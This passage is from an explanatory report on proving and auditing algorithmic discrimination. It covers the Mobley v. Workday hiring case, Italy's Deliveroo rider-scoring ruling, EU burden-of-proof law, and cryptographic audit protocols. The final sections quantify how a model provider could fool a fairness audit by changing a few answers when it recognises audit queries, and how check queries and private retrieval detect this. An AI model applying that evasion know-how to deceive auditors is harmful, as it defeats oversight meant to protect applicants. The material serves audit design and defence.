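In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to opt into the age claim as a "collective". Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason not to notify people. More than 15,000 people have joined.

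Workday also argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive (2026) reports, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age claims could therefore fail on appeal even if the statistics support them.

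State law gives the plaintiffs a partial safeguard. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note that this reasoning can cover applicants who live and apply in other states (*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

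On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify nationwide classes. They allege that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces to learn what a desirable applicant looks like, so the AI may reproduce any biases that shaped those workforces. They also point to rejections within hours as a sign that no person had read the application. If they are right about the training, the same method could harm applicants to many different employers, and a court could examine it once for all of them.

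Workday disputes the claim about training. In two filings on 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit by Potentially Millions of Job Applicants* (2026), it opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and more than 11,500 organisations use the software. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

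### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

The table gives the steps for a claim under Title VII, where Congress set them out in 1991.

| Step | Who must prove it | What they need to know about the software |
|---|---|---|
| A specific practice | Applicant | Which features the employer used, and for which jobs |
| A disparity | Applicant | Results for each group of applicants |
| Causation | Applicant | Whether the software's output changed the results |
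| Job-relatedness | Defendant | What the model predicts, and whether that matters for the job |
| A less discriminatory alternative | Applicant | How a different version would treat the same applicants |

An age claim has the same first three steps. After that, the defendant needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court held in 2005 that this doesn't require considering less harmful alternatives. Lin's rulings on the evidence needed have so far concerned only the first three steps.

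### Which feature rejected the applicant?

Candidate Skills Match, one of the three features, extracts skills from a résumé and a job advert and shows the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the employer had switched on any of them.

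Title VII allows a court to treat a whole hiring process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This exception might apply to a single opaque model, but it will be harder to use against features that customers can switch on and off separately.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature, about 18% of the total, and nearly 500 that had not. If those employers are typical, someone who applied to 20 employers had a 98% chance of applying to at least one that had enabled a feature. This suggests that many people belong in the collective, but it doesn't identify them. An employer that had enabled a feature also may not have used it for every job.

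Workday could identify many of these applicants. It told Judge Lin in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up the rating that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. The evidence is therefore missing partly because of who holds the records. But Workday has a good argument against including people who applied only to employers that left the features off.

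### A disparity without ages

According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. An age claim can't succeed at trial without some comparison of outcomes by age.

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contracts, customers own this data, so Workday does not control it in the legal sense (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but that could require hundreds of separate subpoenas.

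The plaintiffs' lawyers may share the blame. Lin (2026) wrote in January of "troubling delays" in collecting evidence and questioned whether the lawyers would invest enough in the case. According to Law360, she said the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel".

In 2025, Lin expected that graduation years and work histories would often be available as a proxy for age. An expert who assumes that everyone graduates at 22 will estimate that someone who graduated at 35 is 13 years younger than they are. As with Meta's estimates of race, such errors tend to make a gap between groups look smaller, but the proxy would still be much better than no data on age.

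Sample size is not the obstacle to measuring a gap in interview rates between two age groups. If the rates were 8% and 6%, about 5,000 applicants in each group would be enough to measure the gap to within 1 percentage point, and Workday's customers receive that many applications every few minutes.

Lin wrote that a net disparity across employers can be enough, even if the tool does not disadvantage older applicants at some of them. The expert would still need to compare age groups within each employer before averaging the results, to avoid the pooling errors that can distort New York's bias audits.

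### Did the ratings change anything?

The plaintiffs' expert also declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Workday. The company argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job.

Suppose a tool gives a "low" rating to 40% of younger applicants and 60% of older ones. At one employer, recruiters interview 2% of applicants with a low rating and 12% of everyone else. At another, recruiters ignore the ratings and interview 7% of all applicants.

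| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low | 40% | 60% |
| Interviewed, if recruiters follow the ratings | 8% | 6% |
| Interviewed, if recruiters ignore the ratings | 7% | 7% |

The plaintiffs have to know how each employer used the ratings if the disparity that counts is in interviews, but the first row is enough if it is in the ratings themselves. Lin leaned towards the second view in 2025, writing that the central question was whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact, however much weight particular employers give it. She also wrote that applicants can seek an order to stop a practice that makes them compete on unequal terms. An individual who wants money may still have to show that they could have competed for the job without the tool's influence.

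This is probably the most important dispute for anyone trying to verify a hiring tool. An auditor with the ratings and the applicants' ages could measure a disparity in ratings fairly easily. Tracing how that disparity affected the decisions of thousands of recruiters is much harder, and a vendor could escape liability because its customers kept poor records.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the challenged features. Most applications fail at both kinds of employer, so hardly anyone could notice a difference from their own applications. In the example, an older applicant who applies for ten jobs at each kind of employer has a 54% chance of getting no interviews where recruiters follow the ratings and a 48% chance where they ignore them. A better test would compare the gap in interview rates between age groups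 at employers that use a feature with the gap at employers that don't. In the example, those gaps are 2 percentage points and zero. Employers that buy the feature may differ in other ways, so the best comparison would follow the same employer before and after it switched the feature on.

A paired test would avoid some of these problems. An expert could submit the same résumé with graduation years of 1995 and 2015 and compare the ratings. But Workday sends the ratings to the employer and an outsider would see only the rejections, so the test would require an employer's cooperation or a court order. It would also miss indirect effects, such as lower ratings for people who learned their skills under an older name.

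### Is the practice related to the job?

If the plaintiffs prove a disparity and its cause, Title VII requires the defendant to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question" and consistent with business necessity. This burden shifts to the defendant only after the plaintiffs complete the first three steps, whereas an Italian court shifted it sooner in the Deliveroo case.

A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". This is a good reply to a charge of direct discrimination, but it doesn't establish job-relatedness. A job advert may list skills that the work rarely requires, and two people may describe the same skill in different words. A proper check of the ratings would test whether highly rated recruits later did better at the job. Data on the few people hired despite low ratings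 would be especially informative.

If the plaintiffs describe the training correctly, the model learned which applicants resemble the current staff. It may therefore predict resemblance instead of performance, much as the hospital score predicted cost instead of need. Outsiders can't tell from the ratings alone whether it does, and would need to know how the training target was defined.

Workday's emphasis on configuration may also weaken its defense. The more each customer's settings matter, the harder it is to defend the tool with one general study, because the law requires the tool to be justified for the position in question.

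Workday has run bias tests on Candidate Skills Match, but the plaintiffs can't see them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Beeler found the test data privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. The ruling gives companies a reason to test, since a bad result won't automatically become evidence against them. It also lets a company say publicly, as Workday does, that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, while nobody outside can check the results. If Workday used the tests in its defence, it would normally have to disclose them.

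### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A job-related practice can still be unlawful under Title VII if the applicant identifies an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it. This step requires the most access to data. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a different prediction target would nearly double the Black share of selected patients only because they had the hospital's records and could train new models on them. An applicant who has only a list of rejections can suggest an alternative but can't measure its effects.

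Suppose an expert gets access to a hiring model and retrains it to ignore gaps in employment. The share of recommended applicants who go on to do well falls from 60% to 59%, while the impact ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Most people would probably accept that trade, but Title VII does not specify how much accuracy an employer must give up. To create a duty that auditors could check, a regulator would have to set a limit, as Meta's settlement did for housing ads.

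Employment gaps are an issue in the Workday case. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleged disability discrimination, but Lin dismissed her claim in March 2026 because the complaint didn't describe how the software would disadvantage her. The amended complaint alleged that the tools used interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. HR Dive reported that Lin let that version proceed in June. The alleged mechanism is plausible, but the plaintiffs have yet to prove that the model uses any of these patterns. If it does, removing them is an obvious alternative to test.

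The simplest alternative is to switch the feature off, which Workday says any customer can do. That may not reduce the disparity, because the recruiters who would then read the applications could be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. An employer that receives thousands of applications may also replace the ratings with a cruder filter.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. The guidance on algorithms that the EEOC cited in the case is no longer on its website.

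An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private lawsuits continue. The immediate effect on AI cases is also limited, because the EEOC had never filed its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But the agency can demand an employer's records while it investigates a charge, whereas applicants usually have to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss first.

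In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that disparate-impact doctrine under Title VII is unconstitutional as currently interpreted. It claimed that the doctrine requires "racial proportionality" and forces employers to discriminate. Appel (2026), in *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional*, reported that the department also found the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection unconstitutional.

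Pauline Kim, who argued in 2017 that employers may correct biased algorithms, wrote a reply to the opinion with Olatunde Johnson. They argue that the opinion misdescribes the standard of proof, offers no evidence that employers have to discriminate, ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions, and does not bind anyone outside the executive branch (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026).

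Kim and Johnson are right about proportionality, because an employer with very unequal selection rates still wins if its practice is job-related and nobody can identify a suitable alternative. The concern about incentives is more reasonable, since an employer might find it cheaper to even out its selection rates by race than to pay for a study of whether its test works. Clearer standards for proving job-relatedness would reduce that temptation.

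The EEOC is instead close to withdrawing its existing standards. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent its proposal to rescind the 1978 Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review. The Guidelines are best known for the four-fifths rule, but they also include instructions for validating a selection test and considering alternatives with less adverse impact. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, but employers, vendors and plaintiffs would agree less on what evidence counts at the last two steps of a disparate impact case.

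On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the demographics of their workforces, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The reports cover the race and sex of employees, so they would not have supplied the applicants' ages missing from the Workday case. They have been more useful for identifying employers that merit closer scrutiny. In her 2024 ruling, Lin cited the principle that a plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by pointing to an obvious mismatch between an employer's workforce and the local population. Some companies publish their reports, and if they stop collecting the figures, applicants will find it harder to show such a mismatch before they have access to other evidence.

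## The Deliveroo ruling in Bologna and the burden of proof in Europe

Three Italian trade unions won a discrimination case against the delivery company Deliveroo without statistics on its riders or access to its code. They sued in December 2019 over how the platform gave riders access to shifts. Judge Chiara Zompì ruled for them on 31 December 2020, in an order published as Tribunale di Bologna (2021). An Italian law journal article, *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), describes the order as probably the first European ruling on algorithmic discrimination. The unions could win without the statistics or code because European law requires a defendant to disprove discrimination once the claimant has shown facts that suggest it.

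### Two scores and three booking times

Every Monday, riders could open an online calendar and book sessions for the following week. Deliveroo gave each rider two scores, based on 14 recent working days. The reliability score fell when a rider missed a booked session, and logging in more than 15 minutes late counted as missing it. The participation score depended on how often the rider was available from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Together, the scores determined when the calendar opened for each rider.

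| Calendar opens on Monday | Riders | Hours a rider could typically book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Best 15% | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Remaining 60% | 1 or 2 |

The hours are estimates by one witness, Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups. Deliveroo's own witness agreed that earlier access gave riders more choice. Prisco also testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. By his estimates, he lost most of the hours he could book as a result.

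Deliveroo pointed out that "Frank", the algorithm that assigned orders to riders, was unrelated to these scores. The ruling concerns access to shifts, not the assignment of orders.

### Why a strike cost riders future shifts

If a rider missed a booked session because they were on strike, their reliability score fell. If the strike was on a weekend evening, their participation score could fall too.

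Deliveroo argued that a striker could log in and refuse every order. But the app checked the rider's location, so the striker would have had to travel to the delivery zone to avoid a penalty. Riders could cancel a shift more than 24 hours ahead without lowering their scores, but that gave Deliveroo time to find replacements, which defeated the purpose of the strike. A rider who fell ill on the morning of a shift had a similar problem, because it was too late to cancel without a penalty.

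Each group was a fixed share of all riders, which made the effect worse. If ten strikers dropped out of the first group, ten other riders moved up and could book the best sessions. The system therefore rewarded riders who kept working during a strike. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as the day's pay.

### The court's reasoning

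Zompì first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law protected strikers. Italy's highest court had ruled in 2020 that "personal beliefs", one of the protected characteristics, include trade union membership and activity. A 2019 law had extended anti-discrimination protection to self-employed riders, so Zompì didn't need to settle whether Deliveroo's riders were employees. The unions didn't have to name a rider who had lost work, because Italian law lets them sue over discrimination against a group whose members they can't identify.

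The unions then had to show facts that suggested discrimination. They established from Deliveroo's standard contract, its website and witness testimony that the scores controlled access to the calendar and that missing a session lowered them, whatever the reason.

The main factual dispute was over cancellations with less than 24 hours' notice. Deliveroo said they had no effect on the scores, but its website told riders that they might, because the cancelled day would still count among the 14 days used to calculate the scores. Deliveroo's witness eventually conceded that a late cancellation could lower the participation score. The company could have settled the question by disclosing the formula, but it never did. Zompì held this against Deliveroo under the principle that the party closest to the evidence should produce it.

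Deliveroo said that its system did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider was absent. For Zompì, this was the source of the discrimination. A rule that treats strikers like people who skip work for trivial reasons looks neutral but puts strikers at a particular disadvantage, so the discrimination was indirect. Zompì applied the same reasoning to absences for illness, disability or the care of a sick child. (Ordinary illness is not itself on the Italian law's list of protected characteristics, although disability is.)

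The system was also less blind than Deliveroo claimed. Staff could restore a rider's scores after a site failure or an accident that affected consecutive shifts. Zompì concluded that Deliveroo could have made exceptions for other legitimate reasons but chose not to.

Deliveroo could still have won by justifying its rule, for example with records of how many orders were delayed by no-shows or what it would cost to check riders' excuses. Instead, it argued mainly that tracking absences was legitimate because riders were self-employed. Zompì found this too abstract to count as proof.

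Deliveroo had dropped the system on 2 November 2020, so there was no ongoing use to stop. Zompì ordered the company to publish the ruling on its website and pay the unions €50,000. A Deliveroo spokesperson said the judgment concerned a "historic optional booking model" that the company no longer used, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. Booking was optional, but riders who hadn't booked could log in only if a session was still free, and Prisco said he had never found one.

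Deliveroo could have avoided penalizing strikers without identifying them. It could have accepted a general category of justified absence without asking for the reason, or stopped using the scores to control bookings, as it eventually did. Either option answers the best objection to the ruling, which is that a system can excuse strikers only if it knows who they are, and riders may not want Deliveroo to keep a list that a manager could use to punish them individually.

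### From a suspicion to a presumption

The EU directives on race, on sex, and on belief, disability, age and sexual orientation contain nearly the same rule of evidence. The claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that direct or indirect discrimination took place, and the defendant must then prove that it did not. Dawson explains in *Proving Discrimination* that member states may make the rule more favourable to claimants but not less. The rule does not apply in criminal cases.

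This is a compromise between the two starting points that Cen and Alur describe for an audit. The court first presumes that the provider complies, but evidence well short of proof can reverse that presumption. Under Title VII in the United States, by contrast, applicants must prove a disparity and its cause before the employer has to justify anything.

The directives don't specify how much evidence is enough. Dawson suggests that a rejected applicant who can show only that the successful candidate was a different age probably hasn't shown enough. If the applicant was also better qualified and otherwise similar, a court may presume discrimination. By that standard, Derek Mobley's hundred rejections would probably not be enough on their own in Europe either.

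### Danfoss and the secret pay supplements

The rule grew out of a 1989 case about a Danish company, Danfoss, that paid its staff individual supplements. Only the employer knew the criteria for these supplements, according to the headnote in ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991). A union found that men's and women's average pay differed by 6.85%, but it couldn't say which criterion caused the difference.

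The European Court of Justice ruled that women facing an opaque pay system can establish only a difference in average pay. They would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay unless that difference shifted the burden of proof to the employer. The employer therefore had to show that its pay practice was not discriminatory.

The ruling required the comparison to cover a relatively large number of employees, which makes statistical sense. If individual pay has a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the margin of error on the pay gap between 50 men and 50 women is about 8 percentage points, so a gap of 6.85% could easily be chance. With 200 of each, the margin falls to about 4 points, which is smaller than that gap.

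Danfoss is a good precedent for black-box systems because the Court treated secrecy as a reason to require less of the claimant. It didn't require much of the employer either. Under a later ruling, Cadman, an employer usually doesn't have to justify rewarding length of service, even if this leads to lower pay for women, according to Lexploria's summary. An employer with an ordinary reason for a gap can often defend itself by stating the reason and showing that it applied that reason consistently.

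### Meister and the refusal to answer

Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia in 1961, twice applied to a German company for a job that matched her experience. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected it had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person it had hired.

In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law gave her no right to that file. But a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The national court could also consider that the company hadn't interviewed her even though it didn't dispute her qualifications.

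This gives companies a reason to answer, though a fairly weak one. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013 because it found too little evidence to presume discrimination, even considering the refusal. A company that expects its records to look bad may therefore still prefer to withhold them.

A defendant's silence is riskier when the claimant has other evidence. In a Bulgarian case that Dawson describes, the electricity company CHEZ installed meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, instead of the usual 1.7 metres. It said residents had been tampering with meters but produced no evidence of this when the court asked. The Court of Justice said the national court could count this failure against CHEZ, along with the fact that the company placed meters this high only in such districts.

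### A right to an explanation

Since Meister, the Court has used data protection law to give people a stronger right to information about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Citing trade secrecy, Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how it had calculated her score, and what it did tell her implied that her credit was very good.

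In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the claimant was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The Court suggested that the company could instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

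Such an explanation could be useful evidence of indirect discrimination. Suppose the lender with two districts, North and South, tells an applicant from South that her score was 70%, below the threshold of 75%, and that an address in North would have raised it to 78%. If census figures show that most of her ethnic group lives in South, she may have enough evidence to make the lender justify using postcodes.

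But the provider writes the explanation, and the woman can't easily check it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could verify her own. The Court of Justice did not grant her that list directly. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the claimant may see. National law may not make trade secrecy an automatic reason to refuse access.

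This is a sensible way to handle secrets, but it depends on judges and officials understanding what they receive, and it applies to one request at a time. The right covers only significant decisions made solely by automated means, and it entitles people to an explanation of their own result, not to selection rates by group.

### Two directives on evidence

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have attached much more serious consequences to withholding evidence. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence to someone with a plausible claim for damages. If the provider disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless it could prove otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

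The Platform Work Directive of 2024 did become law, and it covers much of what Deliveroo did not disclose. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which main parameters their automated systems use and how much each one matters. At least every two years, they must also evaluate the systems' effects, including those on equal treatment. Workers can contest significant decisions and have a human review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also shifts the burden of proof on employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the platform must prove that the worker is self-employed, according to Thoughts of European's commentary *Zero for 27* (2026).

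Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and only four did so on time, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The four are apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three and wrote that about half of the other 24 were debating legislation. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) noted in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's upper house had only recently asked the government for a draft bill. Until a state passes the rules into law, its riders generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

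### Does shifting the burden work?

The European approach makes the party that can inspect the system explain it, and it also gives defendants a reason to keep good records. A European defendant that lacks the data to explain a suspicious pattern may lose, whereas in the Workday case, missing data on applicants' ages hurts the plaintiffs.

Claimants still need some initial evidence, and the Bologna unions were lucky to have it. Deliveroo's system used two scores, and the company had published enough of the rules for a judge to work out how a strike would affect those scores. If the company had ranked riders with a trained model that used hundreds of inputs, the contract and website might have revealed nothing about the effect of strikes.

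The unions would then have needed to compare outcomes, which they could have done by asking riders to request their own records under data protection law and pool them. If the change in a rider's weekly hours had a standard deviation of 10 hours, comparing 50 strikers with 50 other riders would give a margin of error of about 4 hours on the difference in average change, so a loss of 6 hours would be clearly detectable. The volunteers might not be typical, but the platform could correct that with its full records.

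This is harder for a job applicant who has nobody to pool records with. In a paper on the burden of proof, Beale gives the example of a train company that requires drivers to work flexible shifts around the clock. A woman who challenges the rule would ordinarily have to show what proportion of the workforce can comply with it, even though the employer often holds those figures. Regulators could help by requiring providers to publish selection rates by group, as New York does for hiring tools.

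A lawful provider can also lose. If claimants tested 100 pay systems that had no underlying gap between men and women, two or three would show a statistically significant gap against women by chance. Those employers would have to disprove discrimination, and a small firm that had deleted its old records might not be able to. Data protection law makes this more likely because it requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A regulator could reduce the risk by specifying in advance which records providers should keep for their defence, and for how long.

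## Audits that hide the questions from the provider

A provider that has to disprove discrimination will usually use answers from its own system as evidence. Those answers are good evidence only if the system gives ordinary applicants the same ones. A provider that recognises an audit could give the auditor different answers from those it gives applicants, which researchers call fairwashing. It could also answer the audit honestly and change the model afterwards.

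*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, so providers can often recognise one easily. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public ad library as a "simple test" of how well it tackled scams. Its staff then worked on what those searches returned. A former Meta fraud investigator called this "regulatory theatre". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta rejected that description and said any removals came from genuine enforcement. The case concerned scam ads, but an auditor looking for discrimination has the same problem.

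### Two answers out of 400

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a provider would have to change to pass an audit that it should fail. If d is the true gap in selection rates among the audited cases, ε is the gap that the regulator tolerates, and n_min is the number of cases in the smaller group, then

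changed answers ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

A balanced audit of 400 queries has 200 cases in each group, so one changed answer moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. Two changed answers can therefore hide a gap that exceeds the regulator's tolerance by 1 percentage point. If the smaller group had only 40 cases, one changed answer would move its rate by 2.5 points, which is enough to hide the same gap.

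This example is less alarming than it sounds, because an audit of 400 queries has a margin of error of about 10 points and couldn't reliably detect an excess of 1 point even if the provider were honest. But a provider can also hide a larger gap with few changes. If the regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points, the lender that approved 55% of group A and 45% of group B could come within the limit by changing ten of its 400 answers.

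### Check queries with known answers

An auditor can mix in some cases for which it already knows what the system should answer. If one of these check queries comes back with a different answer, the auditor has evidence of manipulation. Suppose the provider changes m of n answers and the auditor includes k check queries, each with a probability q of looking like any other query to the provider. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of detection as

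1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

If the provider changed ten of 400 answers and q = 0.8, each check query would have a 2% chance of exposing it. Five check queries would catch the provider 10% of the time, and 50 would catch it 64% of the time. If the provider changed only two answers, 50 check queries would catch it 18% of the time.

The auditor could get the known answers by asking people to label the cases or by querying the provider's public service. People's labels are much weaker evidence, because even an honest provider's model makes mistakes. If people agree that an applicant deserves a loan and the lender's model refuses it, the refusal may be an ordinary error. Decisions the system has already given real customers don't have this problem, as long as the model hasn't changed since.

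### Choosing 400 questions from 2,000

Check queries work better if the provider has to change more answers. Godinot and colleagues try to bring this about by hiding which answers count. For a lender, their protocol could work like this:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on 2,000 candidate loan applications.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table.
3. The lender sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the table, which commits it to those answers.
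4. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it picked.
5. The auditor calculates the gap between groups and compares it with the limit.

The commitment stops the lender from replacing the table while the auditor is retrieving answers. The protocol uses the retrieval scheme from *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024), which lets the auditor verify that every response comes from the same fixed table, even if the server is malicious.

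The fourth step relies on private information retrieval, a way to look something up in someone else's database without revealing what you looked up. Suppose the table holds five answers, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor could send the lender five weights, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The lender would multiply each answer by its weight and add up the results, which gives 1, the fourth answer. But the lender could tell from the weights which answer the auditor wanted.

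The auditor therefore encrypts the weights with a method that lets the lender do this arithmetic without decrypting anything. The lender can't tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0, and it returns an encrypted total that only the auditor can read. As the Ethereum Foundation's *A Sharded PIR Design* explains, the lender has to include every answer in the sum, because leaving one out would require knowing that the auditor didn't want it. So the work for each retrieval grows with the size of the table.

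Retrieving yes-or-no answers takes little time and data. With a 128 KiB table, which has room for about a million such answers, Godinot and colleagues measured about 1 millisecond and 8 KiB of data per retrieval. At that speed, 400 retrievals take less than half a second. With an 8 GiB table, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the initial setup and the computation needed to run the model on all the candidates, which could matter if the model is a large language model reading long résumés.

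The auditor could also keep its choice secret by demanding all 2,000 answers, which would give it a more precise estimate. But with private retrieval, the lender discloses no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters if it fears that someone will use them to copy its model. Godinot and colleagues write that the auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600 answers. Private retrieval in its usual form protects only the party asking, however, so a lender with trade secrets should check separately that those answers stay hidden.

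### How much harder is it to cheat?

Suppose the regulator tolerates a gap of 10 points and the lender's true gap is 11. If the lender knows which 400 cases the auditor will use, it needs to change two answers to bring the gap among them down to 10 points. If it knows only the 2,000 candidate cases, 1,000 from each group, it needs to change ten.

Changing ten of 2,000 answers alters the same share as changing two of 400, so a check query is no more likely to expose the changes. But the auditor's random sample may show a larger gap than the full set of candidates, so the lender would fail about half the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to cut the gap among the candidates to about 2.6 points. The table assumes selection rates near 50% and q = 0.8.

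| | Lender knows the 400 cases | Lender knows only the 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | 2 | 84 |
| Share of answers changed | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Chance that the measured gap is within the limit | 100% | 95% |
| Chance of detection with 5 check queries | 2% | 16% |
| Chance of detection with 50 check queries | 18% | 82% |

The main theorem in the paper gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

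(|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

Here d_C is the true gap among the candidates and N_min is the size of the smaller group among them. The square root is a safety margin for sampling error. In this example it comes to 21 points, nearly three times the 7.4 points used for the table. The theorem's margin is larger because it allows for a large sampling error in both groups at once and leaves out the extra precision from sampling a fifth of all the candidates. A lender could not get 21 points below a limit of 10, however many changes it made.

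The theorem also proves only that this many changes would be enough for a cheating provider, not that the provider needs this many. Godinot and colleagues overstate the result when they call it proof that their protocol forces a provider to change substantially more answers, although the table suggests that the protocol probably does so in many audits.

Sampling error affects honest providers too. A lender with a true gap of 9 points would fail this audit about 40% of the time. A regulator therefore shouldn't use a small sample just to make cheating harder.

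### What the experiments add

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and set the tolerated gap at half of each model's actual gap. They then used their formulas to calculate how many answers a provider would change and how likely the auditor would be to notice. The table shows three of their seven comparisons, with 50 check queries.

| Dataset and groups | Changes if the provider knows the audit set | Changes if it doesn't | Detection if it knows | Detection if it doesn't |
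|---|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection is tiny for the social media posts because the gap was under 1 point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates. Auditors can partly address this by choosing candidate sets with more cases from small groups.

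In all seven comparisons, hiding the audit set roughly doubled the share of answers that the provider changed, mostly because of the setup. The theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerated gap every time, so the calculation has the provider remove its whole gap instead of half of it. But the provider was aiming for only an 80% chance of passing, and the ordinary margin-of-error formula suggests that it could get this with far fewer changes. For the defendants, about 94 changes would be enough, and the auditor would then catch the provider 75% of the time instead of 90%, which is only slightly better than the 68% for an ordinary audit. The protocol adds little here because the audit set was large and contained half of the candidates, so the provider could predict the result quite well. It helps more when the auditor samples a small part of the candidate set.

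The protocol also can't show that the lender treats people outside the candidate set the same way. The lender knows all 2,000 candidates and could alter its answers for the whole set. It has committed only to a table of answers, not to the model it uses on customers. Zero-knowledge proofs are an attempt to solve this problem.

### What a finite audit can certify

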